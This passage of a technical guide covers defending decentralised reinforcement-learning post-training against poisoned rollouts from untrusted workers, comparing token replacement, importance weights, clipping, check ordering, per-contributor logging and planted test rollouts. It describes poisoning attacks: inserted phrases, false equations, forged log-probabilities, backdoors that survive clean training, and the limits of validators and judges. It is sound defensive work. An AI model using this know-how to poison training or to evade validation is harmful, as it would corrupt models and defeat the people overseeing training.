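If a node checked incoming text against its own model, a low probability would be very weak evidence of poisoning. A correct solution from a stronger model is likely to contain steps that a weaker model would rarely write, and those steps are the reason for sharing completions. Discarding improbable text would remove those steps along with any inserted phrases.

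Importance weights don't solve the problem either, because they depend on probabilities the sender reports. The main remaining defences are the reward function and a judge, and the judge has to be strong enough for every task members share.

### Replace the worker's tokens

Fanucci and El Hassani's method uses the worker's text only as context, whether or not it comes from the trainer's policy. As in the seeded checks, the network fixes the random numbers for every position. The trainer then works out which token its own model would have drawn with those numbers, and trains on that token instead of the worker's.

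Suppose someone types a five-token phrase into an otherwise honest rollout. At each of those positions, the trainer's replacement is an ordinary sample from its own policy, which will rarely be the typed token. If the typed text doesn't depend on the random numbers, the replacements' average contribution is

A · Σ π(token) · ∇ log π(token) = 0

so the phrase gets no systematic push, however high the advantage. This doesn't remove every effect of the rollout. Its reward still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation, and the trainer still learns what to write after the phrase.

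The network also rejects some rollouts outright. Among positions where the model is not nearly certain of the next token, at least 90% of the worker's tokens must match the trainer's, and no token's total may be more than 8 nats below the winner's. Five typed tokens in 1,000 would barely change the match rate, but if each had a probability of 0.0009, at least one would exceed the 8-nat limit about 80% of the time. The remaining rollouts would pass, but the trainer would still replace the typed tokens.

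Fanucci and El Hassani note that a worker has to know the random numbers in order to sample, so it could in principle choose earlier text with later numbers in mind, which would break the independence that the proof needs. They also give no general guarantee of detecting a forger who stays within the limits. In steps 3 to 6 of the live run, the limits stopped a worker whose match rates fell as low as 0.58, though it may have been broken rather than hostile.

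Another weakness was that the network re-graded suspicious rollouts only after the optimiser step. For 70 groups, the worker lost its pay, but the model had already been trained on the text. An operator has to run such a check before training for it to protect the model.

The controlled experiments used compressed and out-of-date models, not poisoned text. Replacing tokens looks promising against inserted phrases because the case for it doesn't rely on detecting them, but someone still needs to repeat the poisoning attacks against it.

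### What later work has tested

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the poisoning experiments, run them with clipping active, or tested the defences against attackers who adapt to them. Blagoev and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, such as text written to fool the judge, to future work, so their detection rates are for attackers who did not try to avoid detection.

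Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention the experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but treat them as out of scope, because their own work assumes a central trainer with trusted hardware. They poisoned the data for earlier training stages and then ran PPO on the model's own completions. PPO with a clean reward model almost eliminated a harmful behaviour that had appeared in over 90% of triggered responses. When they also poisoned 5% of the reward model's data, the behaviour returned in the larger models, although the same reward poisoning had almost no effect by itself.

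If an operator discovers a foreign habit, further training on clean rollouts may hide it without removing it, so going back to a checkpoint from before the first suspicious uploads is safer.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test that used clipping, in *Backdoors in RLVR*. They trained with GRPO, clipping the importance ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and still implanted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data. But they poisoned the prompts, and the policy wrote every completion itself, so neither clipping nor a log-probability test could have filtered these rollouts by origin.

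The scores can also carry an unwanted trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden preference passed to a policy through standard GRPO, even though the policy wrote all the text and the judge supplied only scores. The effect did not appear when a judge with the same preference came from a different model. An operator who adds a judge as a defence should therefore control its origin as carefully as the trainer's own weights, and a judge built on a different base model seems safer.

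## Count what the filter costs honest contributors

A check that reduces the influence of foreign text also does so for foreign text that would have helped. This loss is small in a network like INTELLECT-2, which assigns the same model to every worker. Text from another model breaks the rules there, so the operator loses only the honest rollouts that a check rejects by mistake. The loss is larger when members run different models and share completions to learn from each other. Several teams have deliberately trained models on other models' text, and low weights or clipped tokens hinder that training.

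### What another model's rollouts can add

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every completion fails, but another model may have solved the same problem. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B separately on mathematics, with eight completions per prompt. SmolLM3 solved 47.9% of the prompts on which all of Qwen's completions failed, and Qwen solved 18.7% of those on which all of SmolLM3's failed. Even a weaker model can do better on some problems. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher success rate than one with 4 billion on 627 of 7,424 problems.

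GRAFT, proposed by Jang and colleagues, trains two models side by side. If all of one model's completions for a prompt fail and the other model has both successes and failures, the first model trains on the other's whole group instead of its own. Across three pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, this raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.1 points over GRPO with the same number of completions. The gain was 1.8 points when the method used completions stored from the other model's earlier training run.

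These gains give a rough estimate of what is lost by excluding other models' text altogether, at least for small models learning mathematics. Making up the difference with a model's own rollouts takes a lot of compute. Training SmolLM3 and Qwen separately with 32 completions per prompt took 92.0 GPU-hours and gave an average score of 34.1, while GRAFT reached 35.3 in 40.9 GPU-hours.

### A low weight mostly teaches what the model already knows

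In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student with help from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Their method, LUFFY, puts one of the teacher's correct completions in each group of eight. If the student's seven completions all fail, the teacher's completion has an advantage of 0.875, because LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This advantage shrinks as more of the student's completions succeed.

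The correct importance ratio for a teacher token is the student's probability divided by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, partly because the two models tokenize text differently. The ratio is then the student's probability, p. It can't rise above 1, so the usual upper clip limit would never affect a rewarded token, and they left out clipping for the teacher's text.

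With this ratio, the student's output lost variety much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues found that training reinforced the teacher's tokens that the student already gave high probability and ignored the unfamiliar ones. This happens because each token is weighted by p, its probability under the student, so the gradient on its logit is p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a rare token.

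To strengthen the push on unfamiliar tokens, they replaced p in the objective with

p / (p + 0.1)

which changes the gradient weight from p to 0.1p / (p + 0.1)². This table shows the push on a token's own score at an advantage of 1. The recomputed anchor is included for comparison, at its first update.

| Student's probability | Recomputed anchor | Ratio equal to p | LUFFY's reshaped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
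| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Without reshaping, the student learns a token with probability 0.5 about 250 times as strongly as one with probability 0.001. Reshaping makes the update on the rarer token ten times as strong, but it is still only 1% of what a recomputed anchor would give.

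Setting the ratio's denominator to 1 would also reduce the weight of honest text, though it might appeal to the operator of an open network because it doesn't depend on anything a worker reports. A token that the right model sampled with a probability of 0.05 would get 5% of its normal weight. Yan and colleagues' runs lost variety, which suggests that a whole network trained this way could lose it too. Reshaping the ratio would reduce the problem, but it would strengthen an inserted phrase by the same factor as an unfamiliar step in a proof.

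LUFFY beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by an average of 6.4 points on six mathematics benchmarks. Other teams have had less success with it. When Jang and colleagues used its update to train SmolLM3 and Qwen on each other's text, the models scored 32.5 and 31.4, about the same as the 32.6 and 31.2 they reached with GRPO alone. This may be partly because neither model had a much stronger partner to learn from.

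### Full weight can be worse than no sharing

Giving all the shared text full weight is a poor alternative. Zhang and colleagues' method, HACPO, lets pairs of models learn from all of each other's completions, with several adjustments for the models' differences. They compared it with naive sharing, which omits these adjustments, and with training each model alone using GRPO or GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one ratio for a whole completion, the geometric mean of its token ratios. The table gives one pair's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

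| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 0.789 |
| Naive sharing | 0.583 | 0.691 |
| GSPO alone | 0.684 | 0.799 |
| GRPO alone | 0.717 | 0.785 |
| HACPO | 0.755 | 0.813 |

Naive sharing left both models worse than before training, even though they are versions of the same model and differ only in their later training. With HACPO, the same exchange produced a gain, which for Qwen3-4B was 7.1 points over GSPO but only 3.8 over GRPO, the stronger baseline.

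Zhang and colleagues don't state which policy was in the denominator of the naive baseline's ratio. If it was the receiver's own earlier weights, the ratio began at 1 and the other model's text had full weight. If it was the model that wrote the text, the ratio was usually below 1, and GSPO's narrow clip range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, would then have removed most of the other model's failed completions and kept the successful ones. Either denominator could have caused the damage. Fred990807's unofficial implementation, *Heterogenous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, computes each completion's old log-probabilities with the model that wrote it, but this describes HACPO itself and doesn't settle the question for the baseline.

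Some of the other naive results should also be read with caution. Qwen3-4B-Base has the same seven scores with a Llama partner as with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen partner, and Llama 3.2 3B has identical scores with two partners. This looks like a copying error, but it doesn't affect the pair in the table.

GRAFT provides a clearer test because its denominator is known to be the receiver's own policy. When Jang and colleagues gave all the partner's completions a weight of 1, SmolLM3's score fell from 37.1 to 28.7, well below the 32.6 it reached alone. Qwen's fell from 33.4 to 30.9, slightly below its score alone. A recomputed anchor can therefore admit enough foreign text to eliminate the benefit of sharing, even when the partner is honest and the rewards are accurate.

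### Separate the receiver's own change from the gap between models

HACPO's ratio is the geometric mean, over a completion's tokens, of the receiver's probability divided by that of the model that wrote the text. While Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with Qwen3-4B-Base, the ratio averaged 1.00002 on its own completions and 0.8955 on its partner's. The average for the partner's completions ranged from 0.862 to 0.936 across training steps. For a 1,000-token completion with a ratio of 0.8955, the product of the token ratios would be about e⁻¹¹⁰.

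A clip range centred on 1 makes little sense for such ratios, so HACPO gives shared completions their own bounds, usually 0.8 to 1.0. For most pairs, the lower bound rises by 0.025 with each update on the same batch. After four updates it is 0.9, which excludes a completion with the average ratio. PPO's objective takes a minimum that preserves the gradient of a rewarded token with a low ratio. HACPO's formula for shared text omits this minimum, so a completion outside the bounds contributes no gradient, whether it succeeded or failed.

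HACPO also multiplies by a further power of the ratio to reduce the influence of less familiar text. In one experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 75.6% without the extra factor, 79.2% at a moderate setting and 77.0% at the strongest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to a trade-off, since stronger down-weighting makes training more stable but leaves less to learn from.

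GRAFT splits the ratio into two factors:

receiver now / partner = (receiver now / receiver at the start of the batch) × (receiver at the start of the batch / partner)

This is the same split as in decoupled PPO, with the partner as the behaviour policy. The clip limits the first factor, the receiver's own change during training. But the two models may divide the text into different tokens, so the second factor, the mismatch between them, can't be an exact weight for each token. Jang and colleagues replace it with a compatibility score for the whole completion:

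s = exp(receiver's average log-probability per token − partner's average log-probability per token)

GRAFT drops a completion if s is 0.8 or less. Otherwise, it weights the completion by s, capped at 1. It applies the ordinary clip to the token ratios, which have the receiver's own policy in the denominator.

The partner reports its own log-probabilities, so among strangers this score has the same weakness as any other importance weight. The score also penalizes confident writers. Suppose the receiver gives two completions the same typical token probability, 0.7. A completion whose writer had a typical probability of 0.8 scores 0.875 and passes, while one whose writer had 0.9 scores 0.78 and GRAFT drops it. A strong model that is sure of its solution can therefore be less likely to pass than a weaker one that is guessing.

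The two papers report different results for HACPO. In Jang and colleagues' tests, it scored below GRPO in five of six cases, by up to 4.2 points. They trained for three passes over the data, compared with one in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and used different pairs of models. They also kept HACPO's released settings after finding that two changes made it worse. Bounds that work for one pair of models may not work for another.

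### How well the gate chooses

The ablations for SmolLM3 and Qwen show what each part of GRAFT contributes. The scores are averages on the five benchmarks.

| Version | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no sharing | 32.6 | 31.2 |
| Full GRAFT, gate at 0.8 | 37.1 | 33.4 |
| Gate at 0.7 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| Gate at 0.9 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| No gate, weight s kept | 35.2 | 29.9 |
| Same number of completions, chosen at random | 35.2 | 32.4 |
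| Successful completions only | 29.2 | 29.5 |

Raising the gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered SmolLM3's score by 0.9 points and Qwen's by 1.5, probably because the stricter gate excluded useful text.

The random version keeps as many completions as the gate would, but ignores the score when choosing them. Comparing the two shows whether the gate helps by picking the right completions or just by keeping fewer. For Qwen, keeping fewer at random recovered 2.5 of the 3.6 points lost without a gate. For SmolLM3 it recovered nothing, so the choice of completions seems to have mattered more there.

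The smallest of these differences may be due to chance. In three repeats of the full method, SmolLM3's score had a standard deviation of 0.85, about the size of its gap between the gates at 0.8 and 0.9. Its mean was 36.1, compared with 37.1 in the table. Jang and colleagues also chose the 0.8 threshold on this pair, although it gave gains on the other two pairs as well. The drop to 28.7 when they removed the weighting completely is too large to be explained by this variation between repeats.

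Accepting only successful completions works surprisingly poorly, though a cautious operator might choose to do it. This is probably because completions by the same model share its habits of style. Within a whole group, the updates on those habits roughly cancel, but if the trainer keeps only the successes, it reinforces the habits along with the solution. Keeping the failures wouldn't protect against a hostile worker, who can put a phrase only in successful completions, but it seems to make honest foreign text less disruptive.

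### When clipping reaches foreign tokens

GRAFT's token ratios have the receiver's policy in the denominator, so they all equal 1 at the first update on a batch. Jang and colleagues therefore train on the receiver's own completions first and the partner's last. Each batch has four updates, and the earlier ones move the ratios for the partner's text away from 1 before that text is used, so the clip can act on it.

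They measured how often it did so during the first 48 training steps.

| Position of the partner's text | Partner's tokens clipped, SmolLM3 | Partner's tokens clipped, Qwen | SmolLM3's score | Qwen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.004% | 0.002% | 34.6 | 31.7 |
| Shuffled | 0.130% | 0.248% | 33.5 | 32.4 |
| Last | 0.277% | 0.440% | 37.1 | 33.4 |

The order of the texts clearly affects clipping, but this clip was a very weak filter on foreign text. Even when the partner's text came last, the clip removed only three or four of every 1,000 partner tokens, which probably doesn't explain a gain of up to 3.6 points. For SmolLM3, shuffling produced far more clipping than putting the partner's text first, but a lower score. Training on the receiver's own text first may help for some other reason.

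Clipping had a much larger effect in a video-reasoning experiment. In *Reason in the Words You Speak*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six completions in each group with text from a stronger teacher. The denominator was again the student's old policy. They classed 71.8% of the tokens the clip removed as semantically important, such as nouns from the question or answer options. In one example, the clip removed "robot" from the explanation of an answer about a robot's identity. They conclude that the student was rewarded for the right answer without learning the reasoning behind it.

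The low probability of the teacher's words under the student only partly explains the clipping. The ratio's denominator is the student's own starting probability, so every ratio starts at 1, however rare the token. The clip therefore interrupts the student after it has started to learn an unfamiliar word.

To test whether this interruption was harmful, Lee and colleagues exempted different tokens from clipping. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, in per cent, on three benchmarks. The averages in the first two rows were calculated from the model's separate benchmark results.

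| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| GRPO on its own completions | 56.0 |
| Teacher's text, ordinary clipping | 35.9 |
| Teacher's text, all tokens exempt | 40.8 |
| Teacher's text, random tokens exempt | 48.4 |
| Teacher's text, important tokens exempt | 52.0 |
| Teacher's text rewritten in the student's words | 58.2 |

The random and important subsets contained the same number of tokens, so the 3.6-point difference between them is good evidence that clipping important tokens hurts. Most of the improvement, though, came from exempting some tokens, regardless of which ones. Exempting every token did worse than exempting a random subset, which suggests that the clip also prevented some harmful updates.

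Even with the best of these exemptions, the model trained on the teacher's original text scored 4.0 points below GRPO without a teacher. An operator who loosens the clip to help unfamiliar text might therefore accept more risk and get a worse model.

Lee and colleagues' solution, Echo-GRPO, rewrites the teacher's text before training. At each position, the student's original model calculates two sets of probabilities, with and without the teacher's text in view. Multiplying the two sets favours words that fit the teacher's meaning and that the student might have chosen anyway. For example, "school of fish" becomes "several fish". Echo-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 2.2 points in the table, but an 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing on average over five benchmarks.

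Rewriting would probably also remove some irrelevant phrases, because the student would be unlikely to write them without seeing the original. A false step could remain, since rewriting is meant to preserve the meaning. Lee and colleagues tested the method only on a teacher's honest explanations.

### A poisoned rollout can look more familiar than a useful one

These experiments support using ratios to limit how much a model learns from foreign text. In GRAFT and HACPO, the adjusted versions did better than sharing at full weight, and HACPO's training became unstable when Zhang and colleagues removed the bounds. But all the contributors were honest, so the results show that these limits helped the receiver learn from honest partners, not that they would stop an attack.

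In the earlier example of an inserted phrase, five tokens with a log-ratio of −7 in an otherwise ordinary 500-token completion give a geometric mean of 0.932. With truthful probabilities, GRAFT's gate would accept this poisoned completion at 93% of full weight. A partner's honest completion with HACPO's average ratio of 0.8955 would get slightly less weight. The poisoned completion would need 16 such tokens for its geometric mean to fall below 0.8.

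Weighting each token separately would shrink the phrase's influence to almost nothing, but it would do the same to useful tokens that the receiver finds just as unlikely. If the tokens in the decisive step of a proof also have a log-ratio of −7, they get the same weight of 0.0009, while the routine algebra around them, which the receiver could already do, keeps its full weight. Yan and colleagues had this problem before they reshaped the ratio. Their student learned the teacher's tokens that were already familiar to it and neglected the rest.

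Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, who ran the poisoning experiments, have since worked with Wendelin Boehmer on F-TIS (2026), a method for this kind of sharing. It combines truncated importance sampling with a filter for off-policy text. According to Jang and colleagues, it is for models of the same family, whose shared vocabulary allows token-by-token comparison. Even between such models, a low ratio can't show whether an unfamiliar token is worth learning.

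## Put the checks in order and measure them

A validator checks a whole rollout, a mask removes rollouts or tokens, and the clip acts on single tokens during an optimiser step. The order of these checks matters most in GRPO, where each advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group.

### Reject before computing advantages

Suppose two of a group's eight completions are correct, and one of those two is foreign. The table shows the advantages when the trainer keeps all eight completions, when it masks the foreign completion's tokens after computing the advantages, and when it removes the foreign completion before computing them.

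| Completion | All eight kept | Foreign tokens masked afterwards | Foreign rollout removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, correct | +1.73 | masked | removed |
| Honest, correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.45 |
| Honest, wrong (each of six) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Sum | 0 | −1.73 | 0 |

Masking alone leaves the honest success with 29% less credit than it should have. The remaining advantages add up to −1.73, for a net downward push. A uniform push on the policy's own samples averages out over many batches, but it adds noise. If the foreign completion was the only correct one, masking leaves seven failures with advantages of −0.38 each and no success to reinforce.

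A false reward can do more damage. If the foreign rollout in the table had a reward of 10 instead of 1, the honest success would have an advantage of −0.11, and the trainer would make a correct answer less likely. Jaghouar and colleagues required reported rewards and advantages to stay within set bounds, which would reject a reward of 10 but not a false reward of 1. Validators in grail-v0 recomputed the reward. A trainer that removes individual rollouts also has to recompute any advantages a worker reported.

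*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) compared computing the mean and standard deviation before and after dropping some of the completions, while training a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. Computing them afterward gave better results. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, also compute both from the retained completions only. The same arithmetic applies when removing foreign text, though neither team was doing that.

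Operators who use verl should check whether a rejected rollout's reward still counts towards the group's mean. According to Li, verl's rejection rules change the mask that decides which tokens enter the loss. The function that applies these rules returns weights, a mask and metrics, but no rewards, so the rejected rollout's reward may remain in the mean.

The token count that the loss divides by needs the same check. In Shrivastava and colleagues' formula, a rejected completion has an advantage of zero, but its tokens still count in the divisor. If seven accepted completions have 1,000 tokens each and the rejected one has 9,000, each accepted token gets a weight of 1/16,000 instead of 1/7,000. verl's mask removes rejected tokens from the count.

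Removing one rollout may not be enough when a single worker wrote the whole group. In one-covenant's *grail*, the network's code repository, each miner generates all 16 completions for a problem, so if one is removed, the baseline still comes from that miner's other 15. Blagoev and colleagues found that the false-equation attack, in which the hostile node wrote whole groups, remained nearly as successful when that node's share of the batch fell. The inserted-phrase attack, which they tested in shared groups, failed at very low shares. If a rollout in a single-worker group fails a reliable check, such as the hidden-state proof, it is safer to drop the whole group.

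Rejection also leaves more groups in which every reward is equal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that dropping such groups while training a 7-billion-parameter model left 62.4% of completions in use. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark still rose from 65.0% to 67.1%, so the drawback is mainly wasted generation. grail-v0 had rollouts to spare because its miners produced three to four times as many as the trainer could use.

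A trainer that accepts outside rollouts can therefore work in this order:

1. Check the file format, the assigned prompt and the reward.
2. Run the assigned checkpoint over the text and reject rollouts that fail the tests of origin.
3. Apply any mask that removes whole rollouts.
4. Compute each group's mean, standard deviation and advantages from what is left, and drop groups with equal rewards.
5. Apply token masks and importance weights.
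6. Clip during the optimiser steps.

The clip comes last because the PPO ratio changes with every optimiser step, while the other checks need to run only once per batch. Step 3 uses the trainer's own log-probabilities, so the trainer has to compute those before the advantages.

Rejection can change what the model learns even when the checks run in the right order. Shrivastava and colleagues sampled extra completions and trained only on the shortest ones. On their benchmarks, this reduced GRPO's growth in answer length by 46% to 71% without loss of accuracy. A rejection rule that removes long honest answers more often than short ones could unintentionally teach a model to write briefly in the same way. An operator should therefore compare the lengths and rewards of the honest rollouts that the rules accept and reject.

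### grail-v0 trained first and validated later

grail-v0 did not wait for validation. Templar Research divided its training into windows of about six minutes. Miners generated rollouts in one window, and in the next the trainer learned from them while validators were still checking them. (Covenant AI, which ran the network, announced in April 2026 that it would leave Bittensor, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports, so this describes the network before then.)

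During that window, the trainer's own guardrails and the miners' fear of later penalties protected the model. The trainer took rollouts only from miners with a good record. A miner who failed the hidden-state proof was banned for 20 windows, or about two hours. The ban kept out that miner's later rollouts, but it couldn't remove what the model had already learned.

Templar Research writes that cheating by a trusted miner would affect only one window, and that this "did not destabilize learning in our experiments". Its published results compare a single live run with a conventional TRL run and include no controlled test with planted cheating. Learning may have stayed stable because the guardrails worked or because few trusted miners cheated.

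The one-window limit also assumes that validators notice the cheating at once. They checked only a sample of miners and rollouts, and a few low tenth percentiles weren't enough for a ban. A miner who altered a few rollouts per window could have continued for much longer.

The run made roughly 320 optimiser steps in 100 windows, or about three per window. The top miner produced more than 7,000 rollouts per window, about as many as the 16 completions for each of 440 prompts behind the training curves. Payment rose with the fourth power of a miner's share, so a miner with twice as many valid rollouts as another earned 16 times as much. This discouraged miners from splitting their work between identities, but it also favoured concentration. Templar Research mentions no limit on one miner's share of a training batch.

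The trainer's safeguards included clipping, an entropy bonus and a ranking of groups, none of which tests where text came from. The ranking might even have favoured one kind of cheating. It ranked groups higher if they had more reward per token, and the miners who revealed the answer in the first few tokens had produced unusually short completions.

INTELLECT-2's trainer read only files that the validators had accepted. Validation usually took less than a minute, and collecting a full batch took about 22 minutes even in the faster of the two main experiments, so checking first added little delay. In grail-v0, waiting for validation would have made rollouts about one window, or three optimiser steps, older. This would probably have had little effect on learning, because the rollouts were already up to eight steps old and the learning curves still closely matched those of the TRL run, which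 used fresh rollouts.

An operator who can't wait for validation should keep the checkpoint from before each window until validation ends, and restore it if a large share of the batch turns out to be foreign. An auditor should compare the time of each verdict with the time of the optimiser step that used the rollout, rather than rely on the word "verified", which Templar Research used for rollouts the trainer downloaded before their validation had finished.

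### Log the ratios for each contributor

verl can log several measures of the gap between the generator's log-probabilities and the trainer's without correcting anything, and Li recommends starting that way. These metrics cover the whole batch, however, so they can hide one bad contributor. Li's example code gives a warning when the average gap between reported and recomputed log-probabilities exceeds 0.1. A worker who supplies 2% of the tokens, with an average gap of 1.0, raises the batch average by only 0.02.

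An operator should therefore store the contributor's identity with each rollout and calculate the five figures in this table for each contributor. The first three rows apply when the ratio's denominator comes from the log-probability the worker reported. If the trainer recomputes the anchor, the PPO ratio at the first update is 1 for every contributor, and the operator should use the importance weight instead.

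| Figure | Pattern | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens with a ratio of exactly 1 | Much higher than for other workers | The worker scored finished text instead of recording probabilities while sampling | The worker uses the trainer's software; many tokens are so certain that both programs round them to 1 |
| Clipped share, negative advantage | High, while the share for positive advantage is normal | Text from another model, with truthful probabilities | Old weights |
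| Clipped share, positive advantage | High | Reported probabilities that are too low | Different numerical precision; wrong temperature setting |
| Largest log-ratio, in either direction | Far from zero, with a normal average | A short insertion | A routing difference in a mixture-of-experts model; longer rollouts |
| Rejection rate | High for one worker | The wrong model, or edited text | A corrupted download, or a fault in the validator |

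The clip removes low ratios from failed completions and high ratios from successful ones, so a combined clipped share would mix the two.

A ratio of exactly 1 was normal in grail. Its standard mining software generated text with one program and calculated the log-probabilities with another, which shared code with the validator so that the results would match exactly. A high share of exact matches therefore couldn't be used to detect cheating there, but it would be worth investigating in a network where workers are supposed to record probabilities during sampling.

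Hardware differences can also move ratios away from 1, even when a worker runs the correct model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers while the trainer used a 16-bit format. An operator who compared one of those Macs with a data-centre GPU might mistake the difference in precision for a different model. The fairest comparison is between workers with similar hardware, the same checkpoint and rollouts of similar length. If the trainer makes several updates per batch, the rollouts should also come from the same update.

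High rejection rates can come from faults in the operator's own validator. *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* (erfanMhi, 2026), a set of changes to grail's code, describes two such faults. When a miner left out a group, the validator's random seeds shifted by one, and that miner then failed every prompt check. Another check ignored the repetition penalty and temperature that miners had used for sampling, so some honestly sampled tokens appeared to have zero probability. If rejections rise for many workers at once, or one worker suddenly fails everything, the operator should examine the validator before penalising anyone.

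### Plant harmless foreign rollouts

Logs can't show how much foreign text got through unnoticed. To measure that, the operator has to submit rollouts whose origin is known.

The operator can prepare the planted rollouts on a trusted machine and upload them through an ordinary worker account. They should include text from another model, text from an old checkpoint, text with a neutral sentence inserted at different points, and text selected from many samples of the right model. The operator keeps a private list of which rollouts are planted, so that nothing in the uploaded file identifies them. The same account should also send honest rollouts of similar length as controls. A final rule outside the system under test removes the planted rollouts before the live model trains on them.

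For each planted rollout, the operator records which check rejected it. If none did, the operator records the weight its foreign tokens would have had in the loss, because a rollout that passes with a weight of 0.001 matters much less than one with a weight of 1. A second test can run an isolated copy of the trainer with and without the planted rollouts, then compare fresh samples from the two resulting models to see whether the inserted sentence has become more common. Running this test with the verdicts delayed by one window would provide the evidence that grail-v0's developers didn't publish.

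Blagoev and colleagues tested judge models on honest solutions and on 100 poisoned completions from each of two attacks, with four verdicts on each poisoned completion. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that wrote out its reasoning accepted 3.75% of the completions with an inserted phrase, but only 74.75% of good honest solutions. Without reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions and 86% of the completions with the phrase. A 32-billion-parameter judge that also wrote out its reasoning accepted 37% of the completions with the phrase. An operator who tested only honest text would have preferred one of the judges that missed many insertions.

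### Decide how many rollouts to test

Suppose a check catches all of 300 planted rollouts. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share m, the chance of no misses in 300 independent tests is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 tests produce no misses, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. With no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

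This applies only to the kind of rollout tested. If 290 of the 300 came from another model and ten had inserted sentences, the limit for insertions would be about 26%. Blagoev and colleagues' 400 verdicts on 100 completions are also weaker evidence than verdicts on 400 different completions would be, because repeated tests of the same text add less information.

False alarms need a separate count. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 70 of 7,000 honest rollouts, and 7,000 is about one window's output from grail-v0's top miner. If there were also ten foreign rollouts and the check caught them all, only one in eight flagged rollouts would be foreign, which is another reason not to ban a worker over a single flag.

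erfanMhi reports no false alarms in 430,650 honest trials of a newer log-probability check. By the same approximation, the false-alarm rate is below 0.0007% for the models and three types of GPU tested. This gives no information about misses. The check uses the median deviation at 32 positions, so it would pass a rollout even if 15 of those positions were badly wrong.

Checking a random sample saves work but catches less. If a validator checks 5% of rollouts and a worker submits 50 bad ones, the chance of checking at least one is

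1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

With five bad rollouts, the chance of catching at least one is 23%. Both figures assume that the check detects every bad rollout it is applied to. The log-probability test found 21.5% of the completions with the false equation, and at that rate the chance of catching at least one of 50 drops to 42%.

When the validator catches the worker, it has checked, on average, only two or three of the 50 bad rollouts. The trainer can drop the others only if the result arrives before training and the operator rejects everything that worker submitted for the batch. Otherwise, most of the foreign text reaches the model, though random checks can still deter cheating in later batches.
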